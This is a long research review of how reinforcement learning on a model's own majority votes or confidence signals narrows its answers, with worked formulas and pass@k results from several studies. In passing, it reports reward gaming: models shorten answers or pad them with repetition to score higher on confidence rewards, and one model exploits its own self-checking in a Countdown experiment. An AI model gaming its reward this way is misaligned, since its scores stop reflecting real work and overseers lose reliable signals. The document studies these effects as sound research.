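Most of the evidence for sharpening comes from models that could already solve most of the test problems within a few hundred attempts. They were trained on mathematics or programming with a pass-or-fail reward and a small group of answers per problem, and training often continued long after accuracy had levelled off. Under these conditions, researchers have repeatedly found that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) makes existing solutions more reliable but adds few new ones and loses more than it adds. Stopping earlier or skipping problems that the model already solves reduces the loss, so part of it comes from common training practices rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

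Reinforcement learning is most likely to extend what a model can do where the starting model almost always fails and the training includes problems of the same kind. Even then, the model needs some way to get from no successes to a few. Partial credit provided this in Manufactoria, while direct training on the task was apparently enough for the zebra puzzles. None of these gains depended on giving the model tools, but Yue and colleagues, who limit their conclusion to current methods, suggest that repeated interaction with an environment could give a model experience it would not generate alone.

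The starting checkpoint can reverse the conclusion about whether RLVR adds new ability. When a base model cannot follow the required format, as on Countdown, RLVR appears to add new ability, while a distilled model already has many solutions that training can remove. Claims about whether training extended the range of problems a model can solve should therefore specify the checkpoint, the number of attempts and the reward. The reward matters especially because partial credit contains outside information about correctness, while a majority vote among the model's own answers does not.

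## What happens when a model is trained on its own signals

Training a model on the majority vote among its own answers can raise accuracy, even though the vote adds no outside information. At first, the gain is sometimes as large as the gain from training on true answers. Training on the vote can also make rare correct answers disappear, which lowers pass@k while accuracy improves.

### The signals

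Most of the studies below use TTRL (test-time reinforcement learning). The model samples a group of answers to a question, and TTRL treats the most frequent final answer as correct. Answers that match it get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0. Co-Reward, a variant, also finds the most frequent answer to a reworded version of the question and adds the two rewards.

Voting works only if a program can tell whether two answers match, as it can with numbers. EMPO instead groups answers by meaning and rewards each answer with the fraction of sampled answers that fall in its group. If six of eight answers mean the same thing, each of the six gets a reward of 0.75.

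Confidence rewards compare nothing between samples. They use the probabilities the model assigned while it wrote a single answer. He and colleagues tested four of them:

| Reward | What earns a high score |
|---|---|
| Probability | A high product of the probabilities of all the tokens written |
| Trajectory-level entropy | A high average log-probability of the tokens written |
| Token-level entropy | Low average entropy of the next-token distribution |
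| Self-certainty | A next-token distribution far from uniform, averaged over the answer |

Two other signals suit tasks without short answers. In self-rewarding training, the model judges its own responses, and developers use those judgments as preference data. In internal coherence maximization, an algorithm searches for a set of labels in which the model can predict each one from the others. Wen, Ankner and colleagues used this method for their Claude-based assistant.

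Wen, Ankner and colleagues fixed their labels before they trained the assistant, whereas TTRL takes a new vote at every step, from a model that the previous votes have already changed. This difference matters for narrowing because a small majority in TTRL can grow from one vote to the next.

### How a vote multiplies the majority's odds

The formula for the optimum of KL-regularized training, which applies to preference training, also covers votes. The reward is 1 for the majority answer and 0 for everything else, so the optimum multiplies the majority's probability by exp(1/β) and then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. If q is the majority's probability before the update and q′ its probability afterwards,

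q′/(1 − q′) = exp(1/β) × q/(1 − q)

Suppose the model is trained all the way to this optimum, the result becomes the new reference model, and the vote is repeated. As long as the same answer wins, each full round multiplies that answer's odds by exp(1/β). The probabilities of the other answers shrink by a common factor, so their proportions to one another stay the same.

Suppose a model gives one particular wrong answer with probability 0.40, the correct answer with probability 0.30, and other wrong answers the rest of the time. With β = 1, each round multiplies the odds of the most common answer, which is wrong here, by about 2.72.

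| Full rounds | Wrong majority | Correct answer | Chance of a correct answer in 16 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.997 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.18 | 0.956 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.084 | 0.756 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.035 | 0.43 |

After three rounds, the model has less than a 50% chance of finding the correct answer in 16 tries. Its chance in 256 tries is still above 99.9%, and falls to 38% only after three more rounds. This kind of loss therefore shows up in pass@16 well before it shows up in pass@256.

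The same arithmetic explains how accuracy can rise while pass@k falls. Half the problems in a test might look like the example, while in the other half the correct answer has probability 0.40 and a wrong one has 0.30. Three rounds of training raise pass@1 from 0.35 to 0.48, because the gain on the second half exceeds the loss on the first. Pass@16 falls from 0.998 to 0.72, because it drops on the first half and was already near 1 on the second.

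### The convergence theorem

He et al. prove that this process drives the probability of the majority answer towards 1. Their theorem assumes that the majority answer never changes, which should hold if each vote uses enough samples, and that every update raises that answer's probability. Their proof uses a stronger version of the second assumption, in which every update covers at least some fixed fraction of the distance to that round's optimum. Without it, the probability could rise with every update and still level off below 1.

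Under these assumptions, the majority answer's probability converges geometrically to 1. If every round reaches its optimum, the total probability of all other answers is eventually multiplied by about exp(−1/β) each round, or 0.37 at β = 1. In the limit, the model produces only responses that end in the original majority answer, in their original proportions.

The theorem therefore predicts that final answers will lose all their variety while the ways of reaching the surviving answer stay as varied as before. A diversity measure that compares whole solutions could stay well above zero even after the model has settled on one answer to each problem.

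The compounding also depends on updating the reference model during training. If the KL penalty were always measured against the original model, the factor of exp(1/β) would apply only once, and the majority in the example would stop at 0.64. Keeping the reference model fixed hardly helps at the small coefficients developers tend to use. With β = 0.1, a single factor of about 22,000 takes the majority from 0.40 to 0.9999.

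To check the assumptions, He and colleagues trained a model separately on each of four mathematics problems, with 1,024 samples in each vote. The majority answers started with 7% to 15% of the probability and reached 98.5% to 99.8% after fifty steps, and none lost its lead.

Ordinary training uses far fewer samples, often eight. In the example above, the correct answer would beat the leading wrong answer in about 29% of eight-sample votes and tie in another 16%, if the other wrong answers are too scattered to win. The first assumption is therefore weakest early in training on problems with two close answers, where the outcome matters most for pass@k.

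### Rise, then fall

In their main experiments, He and colleagues used Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model, and about 17,000 mathematics problems. Early on, training on majority votes matched or beat training on true answers on three competition benchmarks. Later, the vote reward kept rising while accuracy on the benchmarks fell. The model's token-level entropy also dropped faster than it did when training on true answers.

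They then varied the temperature, the batch settings, the KL penalty and the number of samples per vote. Nearly every setting eventually failed, and even a combination of the most stable choices collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data. A KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.005 delayed the collapse by only about 40 steps. The model collapsed sooner with larger votes, within 180 steps with 32 samples per vote and within 220 with 16, while runs with eight or fewer did not collapse during the first pass. This fits the theorem, since a larger vote picks the same majority more consistently.

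The five rewards failed in different ways:

- Under majority voting and self-certainty, accuracy declined slowly.
- Under the probability reward, answers became very short, because every extra token lowers the product.
- Under the two entropy rewards, the model padded its answers with repetition, because a repeated token is easy to predict and improves the average.

These failures would affect diversity scores differently. Distinct-n tends to rise as answers get shorter, so it could make a model that is collapsing under the probability reward look more varied. Repetition would lower the score.

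He et al. call the pattern of rise and fall universal, which is slightly too strong. In their supplementary runs, training on self-certainty stayed stable at every number of samples they tried, though it improved the model very little. Training on small sets of problems did not collapse either. All three runs with 32 problems remained stable for 600 steps, while all three with 512 problems collapsed.

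### Training on one problem

To see how training affects individual answers, He and colleagues trained a separate copy of the model on each of 25 problems, using the trajectory-level entropy reward. In 22 runs, training only strengthened the model's initial preference, whether it was right or wrong. In the other three, two wrong answers became right and one right answer became wrong.

In a follow-up experiment that complicates this result, the researchers trained the model separately on each of six problems where the highest-reward sample was usually wrong. Training reinforced the errors on those problems, yet two problems outside the training set went from wrong to right. They were the same two that training had corrected in the first experiment, and the model's most confident samples on them tended to be correct.

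The researchers also built a set of 32 training problems on which nearly all the majority votes were wrong. After 100 steps, none of the votes matched the true answer, but accuracy on two competition benchmarks still improved. A tester who checked only the benchmarks would therefore have missed the narrowing on the training problems, where the model was converging on wrong answers.

He et al. used the collapse to predict how much a model would gain from reinforcement learning with true answers. Their *model collapse step* is the training step at which fewer than 1% of the vote-based rewards match the rewards that true answers would have given. Across seven models, this step ranged from 14 to 195, and models that collapsed later gained more. The step predicted gains better than the difference between pass@256 and pass@1 did, and measuring it took less than a fifth of the tokens that full training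 would have used.

They describe the indicator as needing no true answers, but their definition compares each reward with the true reward, which requires an answer key. A version based only on the vote reward, such as the step at which nearly all samples agree, might not need one, but a model that had learned to solve every problem would also trigger it.

### What majority voting does to pass@k

Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence on coverage in *Evolving Language Models without Labels*, which compares several label-free methods under the same conditions. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the 500 problems of MATH-500 without the answers, then tested it on those problems and on two sets of 30 competition problems. The first three columns of figures give pass@1 in percent, and the last three give pass@16.

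| Method | MATH-500, pass@1 | AIME24, pass@1 | AIME25, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@16 | AIME24, pass@16 | AIME25, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 67.4 | 10.0 | 5.5 | 89.6 | 32.4 | 30.0 |
| TTRL | 79.3 | 10.0 | 7.2 | 83.2 | 28.0 | 29.9 |
| EMPO | 79.9 | 11.8 | 9.5 | 88.9 | 31.6 | 26.3 |
| Co-Reward | 77.6 | 13.6 | 10.5 | 89.2 | 25.9 | 30.3 |
| ECHO | 78.5 | 10.6 | 10.5 | 86.4 | 30.6 | 31.7 |
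| EVOL-RL | 79.8 | 19.0 | 16.1 | 93.8 | 43.2 | 41.9 |

(ECHO is a TTRL variant that combines entropy and confidence. EVOL-RL is the researchers' own method.)

TTRL raised accuracy on MATH-500 by 12 points but lowered pass@16 by 6.4 points, or about 32 problems. Fifteen extra attempts per problem added 22 points to the score before training and four points afterwards.

The other methods had smaller losses. ECHO lost about 16 problems on MATH-500, while EMPO and Co-Reward lost two to four, which could be noise. Zhou and colleagues argue that several label-free methods share TTRL's trade-off, but their evidence relies heavily on the competition sets, where one problem is worth 3.3 points, so a fall from 32.4% to 28.0% is little more than one problem. The table shows a clear loss for TTRL, a probable one for ECHO, and no firm result for the other two.

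TTRL's losses were larger when the training set was smaller. Zhou and colleagues also trained the model on only the 30 problems of AIME24. Its pass@16 on those problems fell from 32.4% to 16.7%, or five problems, and its pass@1 ended at the same value. The two scores can only be equal if the model solves each problem every time or never, which is the end state the theorem describes. With Qwen3-8B-Base, a larger model, pass@16 fell from 39.4% to 20.0%, and pass@1 also ended at 20.0%.

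The loss extended to problems outside the training set. On MATH-500, the smaller model's accuracy rose from 67.4% to 73.8% after training on AIME24, but its pass@16 fell from 89.6% to 84.5%. Pass@16 fell on all five benchmarks for both model sizes. This weakens He and colleagues' conclusion that small training sets make label-free training safe. They judged safety mainly by accuracy and by whether the votes still earned true rewards, but Zhou's results show that accuracy can improve on other problems while coverage shrinks. The two groups used different models and settings, so measuring pass@k in the 32-problem runs by He and colleagues would be a fairer test.

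Majority voting does not always reduce coverage. When Zhou and colleagues trained the larger model on MATH-500, TTRL slightly raised pass@16 on four of the five benchmarks. Pass@16 fell only on GPQA, a set of difficult four-option science questions. That drop is weak evidence of lost knowledge, because sixteen random guesses will include the right option 99% of the time.

### Rewarding novelty

EVOL-RL keeps the majority vote but pays more for unusual reasoning. It converts each response's reasoning into an embedding and measures how similar it is to the others. A response's novelty is

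1 − (average similarity + maximum similarity)/2

where the average covers the responses on the same side of the vote and the maximum covers the whole sample. After rescaling novelty to run from 0 to 1 on each side, the method gives majority responses a reward between 0.5 and 1 and minority responses one between −1 and −0.5. The least original majority response still earns more than the most original minority one, so a model cannot gain by disagreeing for its own sake.

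The method also includes an entropy bonus, which keeps the model's token choices varied, and a looser limit on upward updates, which lets rare, highly rewarded responses gain probability faster. With all three parts, pass@16 on MATH-500 rose to 93.8%, above the base model's 89.6%, and accuracy was nearly the same as TTRL's.

When the novelty reward was removed from the full method, pass@16 on MATH-500 was 88.7%. With the novelty reward but without the entropy bonus or the looser limit, it was 92.6%, so the novelty reward alone was enough to reverse the fall. When the model was trained on AIME24 instead, pass@16 on those problems was 26.9% with the novelty reward alone, better than TTRL's 16.7% but still below the base model. The entropy bonus and the looser limit mattered more there.

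Zhou and colleagues also took the problems where the majority answer was wrong and measured what share had at least one correct response. Between steps 40 and 105, this share fell from 45.1% to 38.3% under TTRL and rose from 45.3% to 55.5% under EVOL-RL. The fall under TTRL fits the worked example, in which a wrong majority crowds out the correct answer. But part of the fall could occur because training first fixes the problems where the correct answer was a close second, which would leave harder problems among those with a wrong majority.

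A smaller check suggests that EVOL-RL preserves different ways of solving a problem. A large language model compared pairs of correct solutions to AIME24 problems and judged that 11.1% of the base model's pairs used different approaches, compared with 22.2% after EVOL-RL training. This evidence is weak because there were only 25 pairs before training and 51 after, and the check did not include TTRL.

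The same additions also help when the reward uses true answers. Compared with ordinary GRPO on the MATH training set, they raised pass@16 by 12.7 points on AIME24 and 9.0 points on AIME25, or about four and three more problems solved. Wrong votes therefore only partly explain why label-free training narrows a model. Another cause is that every correct response gets the same reward, so the model can earn full reward while producing only one of them.

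### When training beats the vote

He and colleagues found that a trained model can be more accurate than its base model's majority vote, which would be impossible if training only strengthened each problem's initial majority. They applied TTRL to the 30 problems of AIME 2024 and compared the trained model's average accuracy with the base model's vote over 1,024 samples. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the vote scored 50.8% and the trained model 68.1%. For the 1.5-billion-parameter version, the figures were 37.3% and 48.9%.

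The difference for the larger model is about five problems. On at least that many, training must have changed the majority answer from wrong to correct, which the theorem's first assumption rules out. He et al. conclude that TTRL lets the model solve a broader range of problems. Their comparison does not show this, because a vote counts only the most frequent answer. The base model may well have answered those five problems correctly in some of its 1,024 samples, in which case pass@1024 would already have counted them as solved.

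*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* offers an explanation of how a majority answer can change. In practice, each update combines the gradients of a whole batch of problems, which all share the same parameters. With 64 to 128 problems per batch, a problem's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem, and the rest came from the other problems.

In a large enough batch, wrong votes do little harm unless many of them push the model in the same direction. Errors in unrelated directions partly cancel, so their sum grows only with the square root of their number. The useful part of the gradient is shared across problems, so it grows in proportion to the number of problems and eventually dominates, even if many of the votes are wrong.

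The paper tests this by corrupting true rewards in two ways and comparing the resulting update with the correct one. A cosine of 1 means the two updates point in the same direction.

| Source of the reward | Share of rewards that are wrong | Cosine with the correct update |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.997 |
| True answers, flipped at random | 20.4% | 1.011 |
| True answers, flipped according to response length | 20.4% | 0.287 |
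| True answers, flipped according to response length | 31.4% | −0.129 |

(The cosines are estimates corrected for sampling noise, which is why one is slightly above 1.)

Random errors in a fifth of the rewards left the direction unchanged. When the same share of errors instead fell on the longest correct responses and the shortest incorrect ones, most of the agreement disappeared. Errors in majority votes behaved like random errors for all five models studied.

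This helps reconcile the earlier results. When He and colleagues trained on a single problem, the entire update came from that problem's gradient, and 22 of 25 runs only reinforced what the model already preferred. In ordinary batches, what the model learns from some problems can correct its answers to others. After 20 steps of training on votes, the majority answer had become correct on 13 of the 66 hardest MATH-500 problems where it had been wrong, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce. None of these problems was deliberately included in the training set.

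The two accounts conflict on small training sets. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* predicts trouble when a model trains repeatedly on the same problems, because each problem's errors can accumulate. But in experiments by He and colleagues, the runs on 32 repeated problems were the stable ones. Zhou's pass@16 results after training on 30 problems fit the prediction better.

The paper compares two copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, one trained on votes and one on true answers. After ten steps, their coverage of the hardest MATH-500 problems, measured by pass@64, was almost the same, at 86.2% and 85.5%. Training on votes therefore narrowed the model no more than training on true answers did over this short period. The copy trained on true answers was already more accurate under a 64-sample majority vote, at 59.0% against 54.1%.

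By step 20, the copy trained on votes and the copy trained on true answers differed more in their majority answers than in their single answers. Over all of MATH-500, training on votes gave about 90% of the single-answer accuracy gain that training on true answers gave, but only about a quarter of the gain in 64-sample majority accuracy. The run was too short to show the later decline that He and colleagues observed. Over the nine steps in which the paper tracked errors, the errors were already adding up slightly faster than unrelated errors would.

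### Which answer wins

If votes come from small samples, chance can decide which of two close answers takes over. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, worked out the probability. Let g be the initial gap between the two leading answers, measured as the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. In the simplest case, where an update to one answer doesn't affect the others except through rescaling, the runner-up wins with a probability of approximately

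P(Z > g/(σ√η))

Z is a standard normal variable, η is the effective step size, and σ measures how much noise the votes add during training. The runner-up is more likely to win when the gap is small or the steps are large, because with large steps a few lucky votes early on can reverse the order. In one of their illustrations, the runner-up wins 30% of the time. According to the formula, taking steps a quarter as large would lower this to about 15%.

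Slower training therefore makes the outcome follow the base model's preference more closely, whether or not that preference is right, so it can help or hurt coverage. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct initially ranked a wrong answer first and the correct answer second on 113 of the study's 500 questions. On those questions, noise gives the correct answer a chance it would not otherwise have.

In a real network, the answers share parameters. When training lowers the probability of the third and fourth most likely answers, it can also lower one of the top two more than the other. Predictions that ignored this effect would have needed a step size 12 to 40 times larger to fit the results. Hwang and colleagues measured the coupling between answers before training and added it to their calculation.

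They tested the predictions on multiple-choice questions with ten options, using three models of 1 to 7 billion parameters. A question counted as locked once one option reached a probability of 95%. In the runs that continued for 300 steps, none of the 1,792 locked questions changed its answer. They fixed the predictions before training, and the predictions still beat a statistical model fitted to the actual outcomes. However, the predicted probabilities were too extreme for some models and too cautious for another.

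When 64 questions were trained together with shared parameters, the answer that led at the start still won on 68% of them, compared with 83% when each question had its own run. This agrees with the finding that most of the change on a problem comes from the rest of the batch. The extra reversals were not necessarily corrections, since the new winner could also be wrong.

This kind of forecast requires no answer key. A developer could use it before training to find questions where the outcome is nearly 50/50 and reserve scarce labels for those. It can't show whether the answer that training is likely to favor is correct. The experiments also cover only single-token answers, without a KL penalty, and it is unclear whether long written reasoning behaves the same way.

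### Adding an outside check

Developers can also keep the vote but check its result before rewarding the model. In *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026), the model's samples vote on the answer to a mathematics problem, and Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, then tests the winning answer. If the proof succeeds, the responses with that answer get a reward of 1.

If the check fails, the method penalizes the majority answer and divides the reward among the other answers according to their popularity. Suppose four of eight responses answer A, three answer B and one answers C, and Lean cannot confirm A. With a penalty strength of 1, each A response gets −0.25, each B gets 0.33 and C gets 0. The rewards sum to zero, and the model moves away from A and towards B. Under TTRL, the same vote would have strengthened A.

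The penalty directly opposes the feedback that narrows a model under majority voting. However, it also falls on correct majority answers when the system fails to translate the problem into formal language or to find a proof. The researchers report accuracy comparable to training on true answers, with higher pass@k and more diverse responses. This is evidence that training without human labels need not narrow a model, but the reward no longer comes purely from the model, because the proof checker supplies outside information about correctness.

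### Self-judged preferences and coherent labels

Nearly all these measurements come from mathematics and other tasks with answer keys, so researchers could check afterwards where the votes were wrong. The case for label-free training is strongest for tasks without answer keys, where the evidence about narrowing is mostly indirect.

In one experiment with self-judged signals, He and colleagues had a model solve Countdown puzzles and then check its own expressions, using its verdicts as the reward. Checking an expression is much easier than finding one. The reward became less accurate around step 200, as the model began to exploit its own checking, but then recovered. Accuracy on new puzzles kept improving. An instruction-tuned model succeeded with both checking prompts tested, while its base version succeeded with only one.

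The experiments with self-rewarding training on Countdown measured accuracy and reward, which cannot show whether the model found fewer of the possible solutions. That is a serious possibility, because one of the models in Zhou and Li's experiments on the same puzzle became more accurate while losing most of the solutions it had once found. A stable result on Countdown is also little evidence about self-rewarding training in general, because judging an essay or a piece of advice differs from checking arithmetic.

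The published evaluations of training on preferences and principles can't show whether a model's answers became more alike, because Wen, Ankner and colleagues report scores and Fränken and colleagues drew only one answer per prompt.

Theory suggests that training on coherent labels narrows a model, but less than training on repeated votes, because the labels are fixed in advance and the majority answer does not gain support at each step. The reward model fitted to those labels can still turn a slight preference into near-certainty when the KL penalty is weak, as it can with human labels. The labels a model finds easiest to predict may also favour typical answers, which would add another bias, but this is a conjecture.

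Researchers could take the assistant that Wen, Ankner and colleagues trained, its counterpart trained on human labels, and the checkpoint both started from, and sample each sixteen times on the same open-ended prompts. Comparing the answers would directly show how much each kind of label narrowed them.

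## What narrowing reveals about hidden side effects and what it misses

A developer who trains a model on its own judgements of helpfulness has no answer key to check the result against, but might treat a fall in output diversity, or in pass@k on old mathematics problems, as a warning. The reasoning goes like this:

1. Training changed the model's distribution over answers.
2. The change included a loss of semantic diversity or coverage.
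3. Nobody intended that loss.
4. Therefore, training had a side effect that is worth investigating.

This conclusion leaves open whether the side effect is harmful and whether the model changed in other ways. Using narrowing as a general warning sign requires the stronger claim that narrowed models are also more likely to have changed in ways nobody measured.

### What each premise needs

Training nearly always changes the output distribution, so a tester needs to check whether the measured change is larger than noise. In *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, Han (2026) trained a model to write Korean in a shorter, plainer style, then tested behaviour the training did not target. One test counted stereotyped answers to questions that the model could not answer from the information given. The rate of such answers differed by 0.013 percentage points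 between two measurements of the same checkpoint. Repeating the training with three random seeds gave increases that differed by up to 0.68 points, about fifty times as much. Showing that one checkpoint has narrowed only requires ruling out measurement noise, but a claim about the training method must also allow for variation between training runs, which takes several runs to estimate.

Diversity scores and pass@k are direct evidence of a loss, subject to the known problems with embeddings, sampling settings and lucky guesses. Training can also change how well a measure works. Han used two programs to detect investment warnings in the model's answers, one with strict wording requirements and one with looser ones. In the base model's answers, the strict program also detected 68% of the warnings that the loose one found. This share fell to 44% after style training, then rose to 99% after a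 further stage that taught the model to include the warnings. An embedding model or a clustering threshold may likewise suit one checkpoint's style better than another's. Measuring the fall in diversity in two unrelated ways, such as with embeddings and syntax trees for code, guards against this.

Output measurements alone cannot show what the developers intended. If a model now refuses to explain how to pick a lock, sixteen answers to that question will be much alike, and the developers may have wanted that. Evidence of intent has to come from other sources, such as the instructions given to raters or the developers' written goals. Testing on prompts unrelated to the training can also help. After training on mathematics, more uniform solutions to mathematics problems could easily be intended, but a fall in story diversity is almost certainly unintended, because the developers had no reason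 to want it.

### Reading diversity and pass@k together

A tester can narrow down the explanations better with both measurements than with either alone. The table applies when the tester has measured both on the same checkable problems, with k in the hundreds. "Steady" in the table means unchanged or higher.

| Diversity | Pass@k at large k | Likely explanations | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Down | Steady | Errors disappeared; the model settled on one of several correct methods | Measure diversity among acceptable answers; ask the model for a different answer |
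| Down | Down | Rare correct solutions became rarer; the model settled on wrong answers; varied guesses stopped hitting the key by luck | Sample both checkpoints again on the lost problems; check the reasoning behind the earlier successes |
| Steady | Down | Wrong answers replaced correct ones without becoming more alike; the model forgot memorized answers; the checker rejects a new format | Read the failures; loosen the answer parsing; test on unpublished problems |
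| Steady | Steady | Little changed; the model favours different answers but the spread is the same; the change affects other prompts | Compare which answers each checkpoint favours; try other kinds of prompts |

The Olmo 3 results on GSM8K belong in the first row because the models' solutions became more alike, but the models still solved about 95% of the problems within sixteen attempts each. The small models that Dang and colleagues fine-tuned belong in the second row because they gave fewer distinct answers and their pass@k fell.

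The third row can happen when training replaces a correct answer with an equally likely wrong one. Suppose a model gives each of twenty answers to a problem with probability 5%, and one of them is correct. Training then replaces the correct answer with a new wrong one, also at 5%. There are still twenty equally likely answers, so the entropy is the same, but pass@256 drops from nearly 1 to 0.

A steady score is weaker evidence than a fall, because the test may have been too small or too easy to detect a loss.

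Measuring diversity among acceptable answers can also mislead, as a later part of Han's study illustrates. A safety stage reduced the number of stereotyped answers to ambiguous questions from 1,397 to 535. Yet as a share of the questions the model chose to answer, stereotyped answers rose from 86% to 93%, because the model had also stopped giving most of its other answers, and those fell even faster. It had not acquired new stereotypes, since only 18 of the 535 were on questions where the previous checkpoint had done something else. Comparing diversity among correct answers can mislead in the same way if the two checkpoints are correct on different problems.

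### What control runs add

Comparing a model with an earlier checkpoint can't show which part of the training caused a change. To find out, the developer needs a second model trained from the same starting point with the same prompts and settings, except for one change.

Training a second copy of the model on true labels shows how much narrowing reinforcement learning causes even with a correct reward. If both copies narrow equally, the missing labels did not cause the narrowing. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* found nearly equal coverage in such a pair after ten steps of training on mathematics. This comparison needs the labels that label-free training was supposed to avoid, so a developer might have to run it on a related task that has labels and hope that the result carries over.

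Random rewards carry no information about which answers are good, but a twin trained on them can still narrow. Suppose a model gives answer A with probability p = 0.5 and answer B otherwise, and each random update raises or lowers p by 0.1 with equal chance. On average p stays at 0.5, but the chance that two samples differ, 2p(1 − p), falls from 0.50 to 0.48 after the first update, whichever way it goes. Over many updates, chance alone can lead the model to give one answer almost every time. If the label-free model narrows no more than the random twin, its narrowing is little evidence about the reward.

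Han's experiment shows how much a twin can change a conclusion. Han trained the style models on 519 prompts with rewritten answers and the twins on the same prompts with the original answers, using three seeds for each version. The base model answered 18.6% of the ambiguous questions, when it should have said that the information was insufficient. Style training raised that rate by 0.8 points on average, and in two of the three runs the rise was indistinguishable from zero. The rate fell by 1.5 points in the twins. The gap between the two groups averaged 2.3 points, with an interval of 1.2 to 3.6, and it held in all nine pairings of a style model with a twin.

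Without the style, fine-tuning on those prompts would have made the model more cautious, which hid most of the style's effect. A steady diversity score could similarly hide a loss if another part of the training offset it by increasing diversity.

Han could not determine which feature of the rewritten answers mattered. Another version of the training used short answers that kept the original hedges and clarifying questions. Its three seeds changed the answer rate by −0.6, +1.7 and −2.5 points, so a researcher who ran only one seed could have reported an effect in either direction.

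Comparing twin models also can't reveal a fault that they share. Bajaj describes a bug in TRL, a widely used training library, that produced wrong gradients while the loss fell normally. A contributor found it by comparing the code with a published specification. Two models trained with the faulty code might have looked reassuringly similar.

### Side effects that consist of lost variety

Narrowing is the best evidence of a side effect when the side effect is itself a lack of variation. Some systems estimate a model's uncertainty by sampling several answers and checking whether they disagree. For example, a company might send questions with conflicting answers to a human expert. If training makes the model repeat one wrong answer every time, the answers agree and the question never reaches the expert.

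Liu, an independent researcher, calls this loss an alignment tax in a March 2026 preprint. On the 40% of TruthfulQA questions where all ten answers formed one cluster, semantic entropy was 0 whether the answer was right or wrong. The usual score for such methods is the probability that a random wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty than a random right one. With all of these questions tied at 0, that score is 0.500, the same as guessing.

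That part of the result is arithmetic and would be true of any model. How often it happens has to be measured, and it varies widely between models. The table gives results for the first 200 questions, with ten answers to each.

| Model | Questions with one cluster | Average clusters per question |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, base | 1.0% | 9.26 |
| Qwen3-14B, instruction-tuned | 28.5% | 3.58 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 5.5% | 7.27 |
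| Zephyr-7B | 4.0% | 8.01 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 1.0% | 7.87 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 0.5% | 9.31 |

The contrast between the two Qwen models is strong evidence that post-training narrowed that family. But Tulu 3 still had almost as many clusters after supervised fine-tuning, DPO and RLVR as its base model, which averaged 9.46. Preference training therefore does not inevitably cause severe homogenization.

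The size of these differences is much less certain, because Liu's clustering joins answers that share enough pairs of adjacent characters. When Liu used an entailment classifier instead, the single-cluster rate for the tuned Qwen model fell from 28.5% to between 6% and 9%. Answer length also matters. Liu cut answers off at 40 tokens, and raising the limit to 200 on a set of 50 questions reduced the rate from 32% to 8%. Mistral-7B-Instruct looks almost unaffected in the table, but clustering its answers with two embedding models gave single-cluster rates of 78% and 92% on 50 questions. The ranking of model families may therefore depend as much on the measure as on the models.

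The cluster counts from the two embedding models also had a correlation of 0.03, so the models differed on which questions had few clusters. Liu treats the high rates from both as independent confirmation of homogenization, but a tester could not rely on either to identify the questions on which agreement among the model's answers is misleading.

The data only weakly support Liu's claim that DPO caused most of the collapse. In the Zephyr series, the average number of clusters fell from 9.28 to 8.63 during supervised fine-tuning and then to 8.01 during DPO, so the two stages reduced it by about the same amount. The single-cluster rate rose from 1.5% after supervised fine-tuning to 4.0% after DPO, but this is a difference of only five questions (three versus eight). For Qwen3, which showed the largest effect, the developers published no checkpoint between the stages, so the effect can't be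 attributed to either one.

It is also unclear how much narrowing damaged uncertainty estimation. Even on questions with more than one cluster, semantic entropy scored only 0.572. Liu advises against sampling-based estimates when the single-cluster rate exceeds 5%. But in one test with embedding-based clusters, 71.5% of questions had a single cluster, and semantic entropy still scored 0.609 across all questions, about as well as token-level entropy. A single cluster can be informative if the model is right more often when all its answers agree. Showing that alignment training made errors harder to detect would require comparing these scores between base and tuned models, but Liu compared only their diversity.

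A single cluster can also be appropriate. When asked what happens if you eat watermelon seeds, the model answered all ten times that they pass harmlessly through the body, and more disagreement would not have improved its answers.

Losing viewpoints also reduces variety, so diversity measures have a good chance of detecting the loss. After Dierking and colleagues trained models towards one side of cultural disagreements, the models' default answers concentrated on that side, even if they had initially leaned the other way. A model that switches sides passes through an even split. If it starts at 70% for one view, the chance that two samples disagree rises from 0.42 to 0.50 at the even split, then falls towards 0. A tester who sampled a checkpoint at the even split would find more diversity than before training, although the model was already losing its original default.

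Diversity measures also cannot show whether users can still get the disappearing view by asking for it. When the trained models did not follow a request for the other view, they usually also failed to identify which answer expressed it.

### Changes that leave the spread alone

Suppose users ask a model about a persistent headache, and it recommends seeing a doctor in 70% of its answers and waiting in the other 30%. After training, the proportions are reversed. The entropy is still 0.88 bits and the chance that two answers differ is still 0.42, even though most users now get the opposite advice.

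Pass@k at large k would barely show this either. If a checker accepts only answers that advise seeing a doctor, pass@1 falls from 0.70 to 0.30, but pass@16 falls only from nearly 1 to 0.997.

A tester can detect this kind of change without labels by clustering both checkpoints' answers together and comparing how often each cluster occurs. A simple measure is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of frequencies. For the headache example it is (0.4 + 0.4)/2 = 0.4. With sixteen samples from each checkpoint, chance would produce a distance of about 0.13 on average, so the tester should also measure the distance between two batches from the earlier checkpoint. The distance shows that the advice changed, but someone still has to read the answers to decide whether the change matters.

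Han's results on investment warnings come close to a real example. By the strict detector, the base model included a required warning in 27.6% of cases. Style training lowered this to 6.1%, and further training to give the warnings raised it to 94.5%. If every prompt had the average rate, the chance that two answers to the same prompt differed on whether to include a warning would be 0.40 for the base model, 0.11 after style training and 0.10 after the final stage. By that measure, the model would be about equally narrow after the last two stages, even though it went from rarely giving the warning to nearly always giving it.

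Most of the loss during style training was probably due to shorter answers, whose median length fell from at least 1,329 characters to 152. When Han told both models how long their answers should be, the gap in warnings shrank from about 22 points to between 3 and 5 points at 400 characters or more. At 200 characters or fewer it was indistinguishable from zero. (Han acknowledges having no stored proof of which checkpoint produced each set of these answers.)

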